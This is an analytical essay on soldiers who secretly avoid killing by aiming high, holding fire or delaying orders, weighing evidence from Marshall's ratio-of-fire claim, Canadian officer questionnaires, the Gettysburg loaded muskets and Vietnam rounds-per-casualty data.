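# Soldiers who secretly avoid killing: evidence on deliberate missing, holding fire and delay

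## What hidden non-compliance is and why it is hard to detect

Hidden non-compliance means appearing to obey an order to use violence while secretly doing less than it demands. Soldiers and police officers ordered to shoot people sometimes deliberately fire over the crowd, hold their fire while the men beside them shoot, or arrive after the shooting has ended. Claims of such conduct range from the infantry of the Second World War to the uprisings of recent years. Many remain in dispute because a soldier who hides his disobedience well leaves historians little evidence. The subject also bears on weapons that fire without a human pulling each trigger, since they remove the soldier who could choose to aim high.

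Deliberate missing means firing while aiming so as not to hit anyone. A soldier in a line of twenty, ordered to fire on a crowd sixty metres away, can tip his muzzle up by three degrees and shoot with the others. Over that distance, the change lifts the bullet by about three metres, enough to clear everyone's head, and the man beside him would struggle to see the difference in aim. The soldier could instead hold fire, which means not shooting when ordered or expected to, without saying so. The other nineteen shots would cover for him. A driver or column commander can also slow-walk an order, which means delaying it through late arrival, feigned confusion or claimed technical faults.

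If the soldier had lowered his rifle and told the officer he would not shoot, he would have refused openly. Whole armies have refused openly too. *Staying Quartered* (Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham, 2014) compared seven countries where the military defied a president's order to suppress a mass uprising, from Serbia in 2000 to Egypt in 2011, with three where it obeyed. The presidents who were defied fell. Their armies had stayed in barracks or on the sidelines, so observers could see the disobedience directly.

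Research on disobedience has leaned towards visible cases. In *Interacting with Security Forces*, Nennstiel (2025) describes a range of disobedience from covert to overt and from individual to collective, and cites an analysis of 80 nonviolent campaigns in which major defections by security forces raised the likelihood of success by nearly 60 percent. A defection has to be visible to be counted in such an analysis. Hundman and Parkinson (2019), in *Rogues, degenerates, and heroes*, observed that existing work focused on groups, and studied individual officers instead. A soldier who deliberately aims high acts alone, and his unit records him as having fired.

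### What an observer would see

| Conduct | What someone watching would see | What else looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate missing | Rifle up, shot fired, nobody hit | Poor aim, fear, warning fire |
| Holding fire | Rifle up, no shot | Fear, lack of a target, a jammed weapon |
| Slow-walking | A unit that arrives late or reports a fault | Real confusion, a real breakdown |
| Open refusal | A soldier who tells his officer no, or an army that plainly stays put | Very little |
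| Desertion | A gap at roll-call | Capture or death, for a while |
| Mutiny | Soldiers who jointly defy or attack their officers | Very little |
| Warning fire | Shots over people's heads | Deliberate missing |
| Fear | Wild shots, or none | Deliberate missing, holding fire |
| Poor aim | Many shots, few hits | Deliberate missing |
| Lack of a target | Silence, or shots at nothing in particular | Holding fire |

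Warning fire is the hardest behaviour to distinguish from deliberate missing. It consists of shots over people's heads that commanders ordered or allowed, so soldiers who fire them are obeying, and only someone who knows the order can tell the difference. When troops in Petrograd fired over the crowd in February 1917, a person in the street could not tell whether the soldiers or their commanders had chosen to fire high. Some forces require warning shots before aimed fire and others forbid them, so the same shot can be correct drill in one army and an offence in another.

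Shots that miss because of fear or poor aim can land in the same places as shots that miss on purpose. A man who crouches behind a wall and fires blindly will mostly shoot high. Even a calm marksman's shots spread around the point he aims at, and the angular size of that spread, from all causes together, is called dispersion. A soldier may also hold fire because he has no target, an explanation that matters more in battle than when soldiers face a crowd. It is central to the dispute over the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall's claim that most infantrymen did not fire.

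Delay is just as hard to interpret. In January 1960 insurgents who wanted to keep Algeria French built barricades in Algiers, and police advanced on them with unloaded rifles held aloft. Time magazine reported from the later treason trial that the police walked into a 20-minute crossfire while two paratroop regiments stood 300 yards away. The regiments did not move until the firing was over, by which time more than 150 police had fallen. An onlooker would have seen two regiments standing still, which could have meant a late order, confusion, sympathy with the insurgents or a dislike of shooting civilians. One of the colonels, Auguste Broizat, later told the court that he had refused to fire on the crowd and had ordered his men to stay where they were.

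### A commander who sees only part of the act

The officer's difficulty is an example of what economists call a principal-agent problem. According to Harnly's *More Isn't Always Better*, economists developed principal-agent theory in the 1960s to describe what happens when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent. The agent knows things the principal does not, and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. For example, a homeowner who knows nothing about wiring cannot tell whether the electrician has done the job properly. Economists call the agent's resulting temptation to shirk moral hazard.

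Rulers face the same problem with force because they cannot repress alone and must rely on agents who can shirk the order, as Frugé (2019) points out in *Repressive agent defections*. Suppose an officer behind a firing line wants a crowd hit or scattered. He sees twenty rifles rise, hears a volley and sees four people fall. Most of the bullets evidently hit nobody, but he cannot tell which men fired them or whether they meant to miss. If the crowd runs, he may not care. A superior in the capital sees even less, usually only a written report.

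Doing less than the order demands need not involve any sympathy for the victims. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, built a formal model of a ruler who gives a security service a budget B and cannot observe or punish what the service does with it. The service spends S on protecting the regime and pockets the rest. The regime survives with probability αS, where α is the service's competence, and if it falls the service loses a fraction γ of what it pocketed. It therefore chooses S to maximise

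(B − S)(1 − γ + γαS),

which gives S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ), or zero where that expression is negative. A service with everything tied to the regime (γ = 1) still spends only half the budget on protection. A service that would keep half its gains after a collapse (γ = 0.5) spends nothing at all, at any budget the model allows. The model concerns graft, and it is a piece of reasoning rather than evidence about any army. But it gives a reason to be careful with every case of feeble repression: selfish agents underperform too, and they do it most when they expect to outlive the regime.

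Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, applied this way of thinking to armies in his book *Armed Servants* (2003). He calls the agent's failure shirking, and the essay *Agency Theory* explains that the term means more than laziness. An agent works when he diligently pursues what his superior wants, and shirks when he pursues something else, however energetically. For example, a general shirks if he labours day and night for a policy the government has rejected.

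Feaver argues that whether soldiers shirk depends partly on how far their wishes differ from their superiors' and partly on what they expect to happen to them if they do. Earlier principal-agent theory assumed that shirking would be punished once detected, an assumption Feaver dropped. The expected penalty for shirking is roughly the chance of detection, times the chance of punishment after detection, times the severity of the punishment. Open refusal is certain to be detected, but raising the muzzle by three degrees has almost no chance of being noticed, which explains why a man who expects a firing squad for refusing might aim high instead.

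Feaver used the term "shirking" for relations between generals and governments in mature democracies, where the military accepts that civilians may punish it, so the term needs some care in other settings. It also covers open defiance as well as hidden non-compliance. Feaver disapproved of both, and the essay quotes the line that the republic would be "better served even by foolish working than by enlightened shirking". That judgement rests on the right of elected civilians to make their own mistakes, and it is much weaker where a dictator orders troops to fire on a crowd.

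### Why both sides keep quiet

Feaver looks at the problem from the position of those in authority. *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* (1989), by the political scientist James C. Scott, looks at people under authority for whom open defiance was impossible or deadly. Their methods included foot-dragging, false compliance, feigned ignorance and desertion. Scott's fieldwork in Malaysian villages shows how completely such resistance can be hidden. The state demanded a tenth of the rice harvest as an Islamic tithe. Farmers under-reported their acreage and handed over damp grain mixed with stones, and they delivered on average less than a fifth of what the law required. There were no riots or petitions, and only a comparison of actual yields with tithe receipts would have revealed the resistance.

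Soldiers who deliberately aim high are only partly comparable to Scott's resisters. Those resisters mostly wanted grain, land or time, and a soldier gains none of these by missing. But he needs the men beside him to say nothing, just as a pilferer needs his neighbours' silence. Officials also stay silent, because publicising the evasion would mean admitting that their policy is unpopular and their authority weak. Scott calls the result a "complicitous silence". Desertion is somewhat harder to hide than deliberate missing, because armies count their men but have much less reason to count misses. Scott cites an estimate that as many as 250,000 men deserted or avoided conscription in the Confederacy during the American Civil War.

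Soldiers keep quiet about non-compliance because they can be punished for it, even if they only delay. A contributor to Lawfare, an American legal publication, argued that "slow rolling" an order is an offence under US military law and would probably end in a court-martial. Officers who notice non-compliance also have a motive not to report it. Dragu and Gieczewski note that subordinates in autocracies fear severe sanctions for disclosing failure, and that their leaders receive a steady stream of good news.

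Once the regime falls or a court opens a case, soldiers who had reason to hide non-compliance have reason to claim it. "I fired over their heads" becomes the best answer a former soldier can give. He admits what other people saw, that he stood in the line and fired, but denies killing anyone, and hardly anyone can check his claim. In the civil suit over the police shooting at Jackson State College in Mississippi in 1970, almost all the testimony about who had fired came from the officers themselves, and every officer who denied firing ceased to be a defendant on the strength of his own word. Some of those denials may well have been true, but a false denial would have had the same result.

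A hypothetical example shows how badly this can distort a count. Suppose that 20 of 100 soldiers aimed high. While the regime is in power, only two of them admit it. After it falls, all 20 say they aimed high, and so do half of the other 80, for a total of 60. The same shooting yields a rate of 2 percent or 60 percent depending on when the soldiers are asked, and averaging the two would give the true rate only by luck. Testimony is therefore most credible when it hurts the witness. A commander's complaint during a crisis that his own men are firing high is stronger evidence than the recollections of a dozen veterans ten years later, and so is a veteran's statement that he aimed at people and hit them.

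### What each kind of evidence can show

The first check is to compare the number of rounds fired with the number of people hit, much as yields were compared with receipts for the Malaysian tithe. A high hit rate at a known range can rule out widespread deliberate missing, but a low rate rules out very little, because fear, poor aim and warning fire all produce it too. Wounds also show the direction of the shot and the part of the body struck. They are misleading on their own, because hospital records leave out shots that missed, such as those fired over a crowd.

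Orders and reports written at the time rank next. Unlike bullet counts, they can distinguish warning fire from deliberate missing, but they are much better at recording what a superior wanted than what followed. According to Dragu and Gieczewski, on 8 October 1989 the East German minister for state security, Erich Mielke, ordered the secret police to begin mass arrests, and the local offices ignored him. The order alone would suggest that the arrests took place. Although a report that mentions high firing is strong evidence that it happened, a file that never mentions it is weak evidence that soldiers obeyed.

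Interrogations can uncover motives, and a good questioner can check one man's account against another's, but the bias depends on who is asking. A regime hunting for disloyalty will hear too few honest admissions of non-compliance and may extract some false ones, while a prosecutor working after its fall will hear too many claims of it. Defectors' testimony is often fresher and more detailed, and it can be very good evidence of what the orders were and what happened to men who disobeyed. It is poor evidence of how many others aimed high, because the sample excludes soldiers who stayed and shot, and because defectors have reason to protect their standing with their new protectors. Memoirs come last because, although they may explain how a soldier hid his refusal to kill, he writes with years of hindsight and nobody cross-examines him.

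Each case raises two questions: how common hidden non-compliance was among the soldiers present, and whether it reduced the number of deaths. It could have been common without reducing deaths. IGCC, a research institute of the University of California, published a commentary on armies that avoid clashes with protesters, which concluded that "military disobedience can save lives". This is easy to believe when a whole army stays out of the way. It is harder to be sure when one soldier in a line of twenty misses on purpose, because his bullet may hit someone at the back of the crowd, or another soldier may shoot the person he spared. This second possibility is an example of replacement, in which other people or weapons do the killing that a reluctant soldier avoided. The number of lives saved depends on how often replacement happened.

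## S. L. A. Marshall's claim that most infantrymen did not fire

The best-known claim that soldiers hold fire in large numbers comes from Samuel Lyman Atwood Marshall, a Detroit newspaperman who served as a US Army historian in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he wrote that only about 15 percent of the men in an average infantry company fired any weapon at the enemy at any point in an engagement, rising to 25 percent in the most aggressive companies. He called this share the ratio of fire. If he was right, nobody before him had noticed that at least three out of four infantrymen were not firing as their officers expected.

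Marshall attributed much of this to a reluctance to kill. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, quotes the key passage, which says that the ordinary healthy man has an "inner and usually unrealized resistance toward killing a fellow man" and will not take life if he can turn away from the responsibility. On Marshall's account, machine-gun crews fired reliably, but riflemen left to themselves did not. *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn’t Shoot*, a 1989 American Heritage article that brought the case against him to a wide public, lists several other explanations he gave, including that a minority does most of the work in any workplace and that fear makes a man inert.

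Marshall also defined non-firers inconsistently. In one passage he wrote that 75 percent of men "will not fire or will not persist in firing", and in another that 85 percent had not fired at all. A man who shot twice and then stopped would count as a non-firer only under the first definition.

Marshall called this restraint "unrealized" because he thought the men were hardly aware of it. Hidden non-compliance is deliberate, so even by his own account, most of the riflemen who did not fire were not disobeying on purpose.

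### From 15 percent to over 90 percent

Marshall studied American infantry in Korea during the winter of 1950–51. He reported in *Commentary On Infantry Operations And Weapons Usage In Korea* (1951) that, where the ground allowed it, willing participation was more than double the Second World War averages, and most men on a defensive perimeter at night joined in returning fire. The usual figure for the share of men who fired in Korea is 55 percent. Marshall and his supporters later claimed over 90 percent for Vietnam.

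Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and psychologist, combined these three figures into a single account in *On Killing*, a widely read book of the mid-1990s. He argued that humans have an innate resistance to killing their own kind, and that most soldiers before 1945 gave in to it. In his account, the army then learned to condition it away by drilling recruits to shoot by reflex at man-shaped targets, and the ratio of fire rose from 15 to 55 to over 90 percent. Grossman added arguments based on muskets and ammunition, but he relied mainly on Marshall's numbers. In a later book he described a rise from 15 percent in Normandy to 90 percent in the Falklands as a six-fold increase in combat effectiveness. He got this figure by dividing 90 by 15, and it would hold only if every additional man who fired did as much damage as the men who were already firing.

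The biological explanation for Marshall's claim is weak. Grossman held that animals almost never fight to the death within their own species, and that only about 2 percent of people lack a resistance to killing. But Jane Goodall documented one band of chimpanzees exterminating another between 1974 and 1977. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65 percent of subjects gave a stranger what they believed was a lethal electric shock because an experimenter told them to, and 30 percent did so when they had to hold the victim's hand to the plate. People may still be strongly reluctant to kill, and upbringing, law and religion could explain why. But if most subjects overcame their reluctance at a stranger's request, it is hard to see why three quarters of soldiers could not overcome it when someone was trying to kill them.

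The figures also reached men in the field. American Heritage repeats a story about a newly arrived American lieutenant who joined a South Vietnamese patrol in 1971. When the patrol walked into an ambush, the experienced soldiers took cover and tried to locate the enemy. The lieutenant jumped up and emptied his magazine, and an American captain had to tackle him. The lieutenant explained that his instructors had taught him that only a quarter of troops fire, so someone has to set an example at once.

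### Where the numbers came from

Marshall said he got the ratio from group interviews. He would assemble a rifle company after a fight and question everyone together, taking two to four days to reconstruct one day of combat. The number of companies he claimed to have interviewed kept changing. It was about 400 in *Men Against Fire*, 603 in lectures at Fort Leavenworth and "something over 500" by 1957.

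Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, examined these claims in a 1988 article in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute. At two days each, 400 interviews would take 800 days. Marshall reached Britain in late June 1944, about 320 days before Germany surrendered, which was enough time for about 160 interviews if he never travelled or took a day off. American Heritage reports that, by Spiller's most generous calculation, Marshall would have finished the 400 interviews in October or November 1946, around the time he was writing the book.

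Spiller also looked for the statistics and could not find them. Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no sign of the calculations that such a ratio would need, and nothing in his letters suggests that he was collecting figures. John Westover, the captain who travelled across Europe with him and usually sat in on the interviews, did not remember Marshall ever asking about soldiers refusing to fire. Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in Germany and took Marshall's claim personally, found one set of interview notes in the archive of a Maryland National Guard division. The soldiers in those notes repeatedly mention firing their weapons. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

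Marshall certainly held long group interviews on Makin, a Pacific island that American troops attacked in November 1943, so evidence for his ratio should appear there if it appears anywhere. But the army's official account of the battle, which two colleagues edited from Marshall's manuscript, describes "trigger-happy" men. After a false report of Japanese soldiers in the trees, the troops fired at bushes until the place was ablaze and kept firing when officers shouted at them to stop. According to a passage in Marshall's memoirs that Engen cites, Marshall saw the wild firing himself but decided not to report it because he already believed that too little fire was the more serious problem.

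Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, published the recollections of Frank Brennan, who witnessed some of Marshall's interviews in Korea. Brennan was a lieutenant at the headquarters of the 7th Infantry Division when Marshall visited in April 1953, and he escorted Marshall to the front two or three times. He recalled that about half a dozen exhausted enlisted men would gather in a sandbag bunker, with no officers or wounded present, and talk for an hour or two while Marshall took brief notes on a steno pad. Marshall asked where they had been and what they had seen. Firing came up only incidentally, and he did not press the men on how much they had fired.

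Brennan had read *Men Against Fire* at infantry school and asked Marshall whether he could support its percentages. Marshall assured him that he could. When Chambers asked Brennan whether this meant Marshall had tried to quantify them, Brennan was no longer sure he had ever received a definite answer. Chambers concluded that the one-quarter figure was probably a guess.

Brennan was recalling events almost fifty years later, and he never saw Marshall at work in Europe. But his account agrees with Westover's on the main point, and he had no grudge, since he thought the interviews were a very good way to reconstruct a fight.

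Marshall's 1951 report claims that more men fired in Korea, but the passage gives no count of them. It only compares Korea with the averages of the Second World War, which Spiller could not trace. Marshall did collect figures on carbine misfires. He asked companies for a show of hands and reported results from 30 percent in the lowest company to 80 and 85 percent in some others. He also noted that companies in Korea were acutely conscious of the firing issue and anxious to know how they compared with the average, so soldiers would probably have told a visiting general that they fired.

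### The Canadian questionnaires

Marshall's lack of data does not prove him wrong, so historians needed independent evidence on firing from the same war. Engen found some in the Canadian national archives in Ottawa. According to History News Network's *Historian analyzes Second World War surveys*, the British army had designed a long questionnaire on battle experience, and Canadian captains, majors and lieutenant colonels completed it as they left the front line in Italy and northwest Europe in 1944 and 1945. Book and Sword's *Against A Noble Lie* (2021), a review of Engen's book, points out that they did so within a few weeks of leaving combat and for an internal military audience.

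The forms had detailed questions about the use of weapons, cooperation between the infantry and other arms, and general effectiveness in combat (Engen 2008, *Canadians Against Fire*). They also had a question about which weapons had the most effect on morale, and officers could add their own comments. In the 161 forms Engen read, no officer complained that his men's volume of fire was too low or that large numbers of them took no part. A few mentioned men who failed to join in, usually when writing about combat fatigue or green replacements. Officers worried more about too much fire. New troops shot at shadows and noises, which gave away their position to German artillery, and sometimes they hit civilians or their own side.

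The questionnaires have a serious limit, because an officer hears the volume of fire, which doesn't show what share of his men are firing. Twenty soldiers firing fifty rounds each use as much ammunition as a hundred soldiers firing ten rounds each, and a major could complain of waste in both cases. A man who wanted to hold fire would also have hidden it, especially from his officers. The questionnaires therefore can't support the claim in the press extract that the "vast majority" of Canadian infantrymen took part in firefights.

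The questionnaire's results also depend on who answered it. Dickenson (2015), a retired lieutenant colonel who reviewed the book, wanted an analysis of the questionnaire's validity and reliability, and a comparison of Canadian return rates and answers with British ones. Company and platoon leaders in Normandy suffered casualties of 30 percent a month, and those who were killed could not respond. The officers who did respond may have wanted to speak well of their men, although they freely criticised them for shooting too much.

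Even so, the forms make a ratio of 15 percent very hard to believe. Leinbaugh's remark about patrols shows why. If only 15 percent of men would ever fire and an officer picked six men at random for a patrol, the chance that none of them would shoot would be 0.85 to the sixth power, or about 38 percent. Officers could hardly have overlooked so many defenceless patrols for months, even if they missed a few men not firing in a noisy company attack.

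Two other wartime studies questioned ordinary soldiers as well as their commanders. Between June 1944 and May 1945, a British weapons research staff with a Canadian wing visited more than 100 rifle companies in northwest Europe and interviewed commanding officers, junior officers and privates about how they used their weapons. Engen found no sign of widespread failure to fire in the staff's work, but adds that the lack of any mention is not positive evidence that men fired. The American sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed US soldiers about the mistakes of inexperienced men. The soldiers named shooting before seeing a target far more often than freezing or a lack of aggression.

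### What one interview per action can show

Engen's second argument works even if all of Marshall's figures are correct. Marshall rarely stayed with a company for more than a few days and had no time to go back, so at best he learned who fired in one action. He could not know whether the same men failed to fire in the next one.

If 20 men in a company of 100 fire in each action, a single interview with the company would give a ratio of 20 percent, whether or not they are the same 20 men each time. If they are always the same men, the other 80 have still never fired after ten actions. If instead every man has a one-in-five chance of firing each time, depending on where he happens to be, the share who have never fired after *n* actions is 0.8 to the power *n*. That is 33 percent after five actions and 11 percent after ten, so nearly every man fires eventually. Marshall's theory of an inner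 resistance requires something close to the first case.

Men also fail to fire for many reasons, most of them unrelated to disobedience. The first column below draws on Engen's list, and the other two apply the definition of hidden non-compliance to it.

| Why a man did not fire | Did he choose it? | Was he secretly disobeying? |
|---|---|---|
| A resistance to killing that he does not notice | No | No |
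| Fear or battle exhaustion | Mostly not | No, unless he is using it as an excuse |
| No target, or no clear line of fire | No | No |
| Fire discipline, or an order to wait | Yes | No, he is obeying |
| Mutual restraint with the enemy, as in trench truces | Yes | Usually |
| Malingering or passive resistance | Yes | Yes |

Only the last two rows clearly describe hidden non-compliance, and a man in either of them may simply want to stay alive.

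Lack of opportunity alone could account for much of the non-firing Marshall reported. Leinbaugh pointed out that in a standard attack, a company keeps one of its platoons in reserve. With three rifle platoons, a third of the riflemen might have no chance to shoot, however willing they were. Marshall recognised the problem in Korea, where an attack along a narrow ridge might leave only the two or three men at the front able to fire, with the rest strung out behind them.

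Engen gives most attention to fire discipline, which means deliberately holding fire until it will do the most good. Canadian manuals taught it throughout the war. Lieutenant-General Harry Crerar told his commanders in March 1943 that officers back from North Africa all agreed that troops opened fire too soon, which gave away their position and used up ammunition they would need later. The British and Canadian weapons staff reported in May 1945 that defending units had tried to surprise the enemy by waiting until he was close. On this view, a soldier who held his fire could have been showing good training, but Marshall would have counted it as a failure.

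### What can be said for Marshall

The best-documented part of the defence of Marshall concerns Korea. In a 2002 article, "Right for the Wrong Reasons", the military historian Kelly Jordan accepted Marshall's Korean figures but rejected the idea that training inspired by *Men Against Fire* had produced them. According to Chambers, Jordan credited smaller squads and more automatic weapons instead.

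Suppose, for example, that a man with an automatic rifle always fires and that an ordinary rifleman fires one time in ten. In a squad of twelve with one automatic rifle, an average of 17.5 percent of the men then fire. If the army cuts the squad to nine and adds a second automatic rifle, the average rises to 30 percent, although no rifleman has become more willing to shoot. That is well short of 55 percent, so on these assumptions something else must have changed too. Marshall mentioned the constant danger of encirclement in Korea, where men knew that their survival depended mainly on active fire. Either explanation undermines Grossman's account, in which conditioning caused most of the increase.

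Lionel Wigram, a British officer who had helped to develop the army's battle training, independently reached a view of the infantry similar to Marshall's. After fighting in Sicily in 1943, he reported that a platoon of about 22 men contained roughly six "gutful" men who would go anywhere, a dozen "sheep" who would follow a short way behind if someone led them well, and four to six who would run away. Six out of 22 is 27 percent, which is close to Marshall's upper figure. Wigram wrote during the war and from his own combat experience, so his report deserves more trust than *Men Against Fire*. But he sorted men by their courage in advancing under fire and did not count who used a weapon. His report gives no reason to think that the sheep were sparing Germans.

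Some American complaints about men not firing also predate Marshall's book. Engen found some in bulletins that the British War Office circulated in April and November 1944, and he accepts that non-firing seems to have worried parts of the US Army at some points in the war. Other American reports from the same series praise fire discipline or criticise excessive shooting. Canadian results cannot settle what happened in American companies, because the two armies differed in training and in their mix of volunteers and conscripts. Engen grants only that Marshall might have come across low volumes of fire in some American companies at certain times.

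According to History News Network, Marshall's grandson, the newspaper columnist John Marshall, said that reports by several combat historians in the Marshall collection in Texas confirmed the ratio. American Heritage stood by its article, but its editor admitted that "Marshall may or may not have been right". The argument was still going in 2021. In War Room's *SLAM Fest*, a US Army War College discussion, Matthew Ford praised Marshall for making readers think about battle differently and had little patience with historians' complaints about his accuracy. That is a reasonable defence of Marshall as a writer, but it is not evidence for the ratio. Spiller also credited him with popularising the group interview.

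Veterans mostly rejected Marshall's claim with contempt. General James Gavin, who had led the 82nd Airborne Division, said that all of his infantry fired their weapons, and a sergeant from Leinbaugh's company asked whether Marshall thought they had clubbed the Germans to death. This testimony is weaker evidence than it seems, because veterans of a popular war have reason to say that they fired. The Canadian forms are better evidence because officers filled them in before anyone had accused the infantry of not firing.

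### From battlefields to crowds

Marshall's 15 percent, even if exactly right, describes men facing armed enemies who were shooting back. A rifleman in Normandy often could not see anyone to shoot at, and if he fired he risked showing a German machine-gunner where he was. A soldier facing a crowd can see plenty of people at close range, and usually few or none of them can return fire. Two of the main reasons for not firing in battle are largely absent, so one might expect more men to fire.

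Other reasons for holding fire get much stronger. The people in front of the soldier may be unarmed, speak his language and come from towns like his own. Sparing them doesn't usually endanger him or his friends, the way sparing an enemy soldier might, and a court may one day ask him what he did. These differences would lower the ratio. We can't tell from battlefield figures which set of changes matters more.

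Soldiers lined up in front of a crowd are also easier to supervise than infantrymen in the Second World War, who spread out and hid, often out of their sergeants' sight. Marshall reported that in Korea, sergeants and junior officers got more fire from a passive man by staying next to him until he used his weapon. An officer a few steps behind the line puts every soldier under similar pressure, because he may notice who isn't firing. The safest course for a reluctant soldier there is to shoot and miss. Marshall would have counted him as a firer, so a company in which every man deliberately fired over the crowd would have a ratio of fire of 100 percent.

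## Why rounds fired per casualty do not show deliberate missing

Grossman's second argument for a widespread reluctance to kill does not depend on Marshall's interviews. Soldiers carried weapons that could hit at the ranges where they fought, yet in battle they fired hundreds or thousands of rounds for each person they hit. Grossman concluded that most soldiers meant to miss or only pretended to shoot. But a round can miss for many reasons, and the total number of rounds fired does not show how many misses were deliberate. If it did, it would be very useful, because armies often count their ammunition and casualties, while hardly anyone records where soldiers aim.

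### Grossman's figures and their sources

The evidence that muskets could hit their targets comes from a Prussian test of the late 1700s. A battalion fired smoothbore muskets at a target 100 feet long and six feet high, which represented an enemy unit. The men hit it with 25 percent of their shots at 225 yards, 40 percent at 150 yards and 60 percent at 75 yards. Grossman, in *Defeating the Enemy's Will*, takes these results from *Soldiers*, a book by the historians John Keegan and Richard Holmes.

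A real enemy unit is easier to miss than that target, because bullets can pass between the men. The target covered about 56 square metres. *Small Arms, Small Data* (Salt, 2016) gives NATO's target area for a standing man as 0.37 square metres, so a rank of fifty men, each with two feet of the line, would fill only about 18 square metres of the target's area. If the shots fell evenly over the target, two-thirds of the "hits" would have missed the men. The 60 percent hit rate at 75 yards would then fall to about 20 percent, even without enemy fire.

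Grossman contrasts the test with the battle of Belgrade in 1717, where two Imperial battalions held their fire until the Turks were thirty paces away, hit only 32 of them, and lost the position at once. The shooting was poor, but this was a single volley, fired by a different army decades before the Prussian test, and the survivors are unlikely to have counted Turkish casualties carefully. The men also had a very strong reason to hit, so Belgrade is weak evidence of deliberate missing. In Grossman's other striking case, a company at Vicksburg in 1863 fired volley after volley at an enemy company fifteen steps away without hitting anyone, but it was firing at night.

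His best evidence that soldiers shot high comes from Ardant du Picq, a French officer who surveyed other officers in the 1860s. One replied that a good many soldiers fired into the air at long distances. Another had seen men fire almost in the air without aiming, as if they wanted to stun themselves. These officers are credible because they were criticising their own army, but the second officer's explanation sounds much more like fear than a wish to spare the enemy.

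The most extreme figure is 50,000 rounds for every enemy casualty the US Army inflicted in Vietnam, which Grossman cites several times in *On Killing*. In *Bang on Target?*, Hall and Ross (2009) traced it to a 1978 book by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which cited studies at Johns Hopkins University and gave a range of 10,000 to 50,000. They suspect the figure is a gross overestimate. It also fits badly with Grossman's own history of training, in which over 90 percent of American soldiers in Vietnam were willing to fire. By his account, the war in which the most ammunition was wasted also had the fewest reluctant soldiers. In an endnote, Grossman sensibly attributes the figure to automatic weapons and to tactics such as shooting into likely cover to see whether anyone is there, neither of which involves reluctance to kill.

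### The loaded muskets at Gettysburg

For the American Civil War, Grossman relies on the muskets that soldiers left on the ground at Gettysburg in July 1863. Union forces recovered 27,574 after the battle. By his figures, 24,000 were loaded and 12,000 held more than one load, including 6,000 with three to ten loads and one with 23. *Mystery of the 27,574 muskets collected at Gettysburg* (2025), a blog post, quotes his argument that soldiers spent about 95 percent of their time in a firefight loading, so most of the men who fell should have dropped an empty musket.

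Grossman believes that thousands of soldiers secretly disobeyed orders to fire by "mock firing". In his account, a man would load carefully, raise his musket with the others and not pull the trigger, perhaps imitating the recoil. Then he would ram a second load on top of the first.

Grossman took the numbers from a collectors' encyclopedia. Charles Pate, who researches US Army ordnance records, found the original report in the National Archives and described it in a letter in Civil War News, *Provenance of Loaded Muskets Recovered From Gettysburg* (2017). J. Dudley, the master armorer at the Washington Arsenal, wrote the report on 4 January 1864. According to Dudley, about half of the 24,000 loaded muskets held two loads, a quarter held three to ten, and the rest held one. That makes about 18,000 with more than one load, 50% more than Grossman's 12,000.

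The details of the report do not support Grossman, although the larger number seems to. Some muskets had two to six balls on a single charge of powder. In others the ball lay at the bottom of the barrel with the powder on top of it. Some contained as many as six unopened paper cartridges. About 6,000 held a Johnston & Dow patent cartridge, and many of these had stuck halfway down, often because the soldier had put the ball end in first. A panicking or badly trained man would make all of these mistakes, but a man who only pretended to shoot had no reason to load his musket wrongly.

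Bilby (2017), in *Multiple Musket Loads Revisited*, suggests a mechanical cause for the stuck cartridges. Dudley found most of them in Enfield rifles, and most Enfields had a slightly narrower bore than the American Springfield. Residue from burnt powder narrowed the bore further. The 20th Maine had trouble loading ordinary ammunition into its Enfields after the first few rounds at Gettysburg.

Misfires explain how a soldier willing to shoot could load twice. When he pulled the trigger, a hammer struck a small percussion cap, and the flash passed into the powder at the bottom of the barrel. If the cap had fallen off, or a ball lay where the powder should be, the musket did not fire. In a volley of a hundred muskets, the soldier could easily fail to notice this and load again. In *Discarded rifles after Gettysburg*, a forum discussion started by NH Civil War Gal, a Civil War re-enactor described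 doing this. His cap fell off as he ran down a hill, he "fired" with about a hundred others, and he noticed only after he had put in a second load. He made this mistake without the stress of real combat. If the fault was at the bottom of the barrel, each later load would fail too, and the unfired loads would build up.

Grossman anticipated part of this objection, replying that a soldier who loads twice by accident can still shoot because the first load pushes out the second. This is true only if the lowest charge ignites. He added that a man whose musket really jammed would drop it and pick up another. He is probably right, but this weakens his argument, because the dropped muskets are the ones Dudley examined.

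Suppose 100,000 men go into battle and 5,000 of their muskets jam. The owners throw all 5,000 away. One in ten of the other 95,000 men also drops his musket, because he is hit or runs. The armorer then receives 14,500 muskets, 34 percent of them jammed, although only 5 percent of the army's muskets jammed.

The British historian Paddy Griffith, whom *Mystery of the 27,574 muskets collected at Gettysburg* also quotes, made a correction of this kind. He compared the 12,000 multiply loaded muskets with all the muskets in the battle and got about 9 percent. Dudley's 18,000 would raise that to 13 or 14 percent. Griffith thought the true share was higher still, since the Confederates had salvaged some muskets and other soldiers had kept theirs. He blamed faulty handling for the multiple loading, as did the Army of the Potomac. According to Bilby, the army ordered in January 1864 that every soldier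 load and fire his musket in front of an officer before the next campaign, because muskets had been found on the battlefield "loaded to the muzzle".

Some men at Gettysburg may well have pretended to fire. But Grossman also believed that soldiers commonly fired over the enemy's heads. This was a much easier way to avoid killing, because it fooled the men nearby just as well and left the soldier with a working weapon if the enemy reached him.

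### What a count of rounds includes

The Australian records from Vietnam are much better than the American estimate. Hall and Ross used a database of 4,100 engagements fought by the 1st Australian Task Force, which they think is more than 95 percent of the total. The database gives the average number of shots per enemy casualty for each weapon and each kind of fight.

| Weapon | Patrol encounter | Ambush of the enemy | Attack on bunkers | Security or defence |
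|---|---|---|---|---|
| M60 machine gun | 619 | 495 | 1,310 | 761 |
| M16 rifle | 232 | 319 | 679 | 307 |
| Self-loading rifle (SLR) | 187 | 222 | 517 | 174 |

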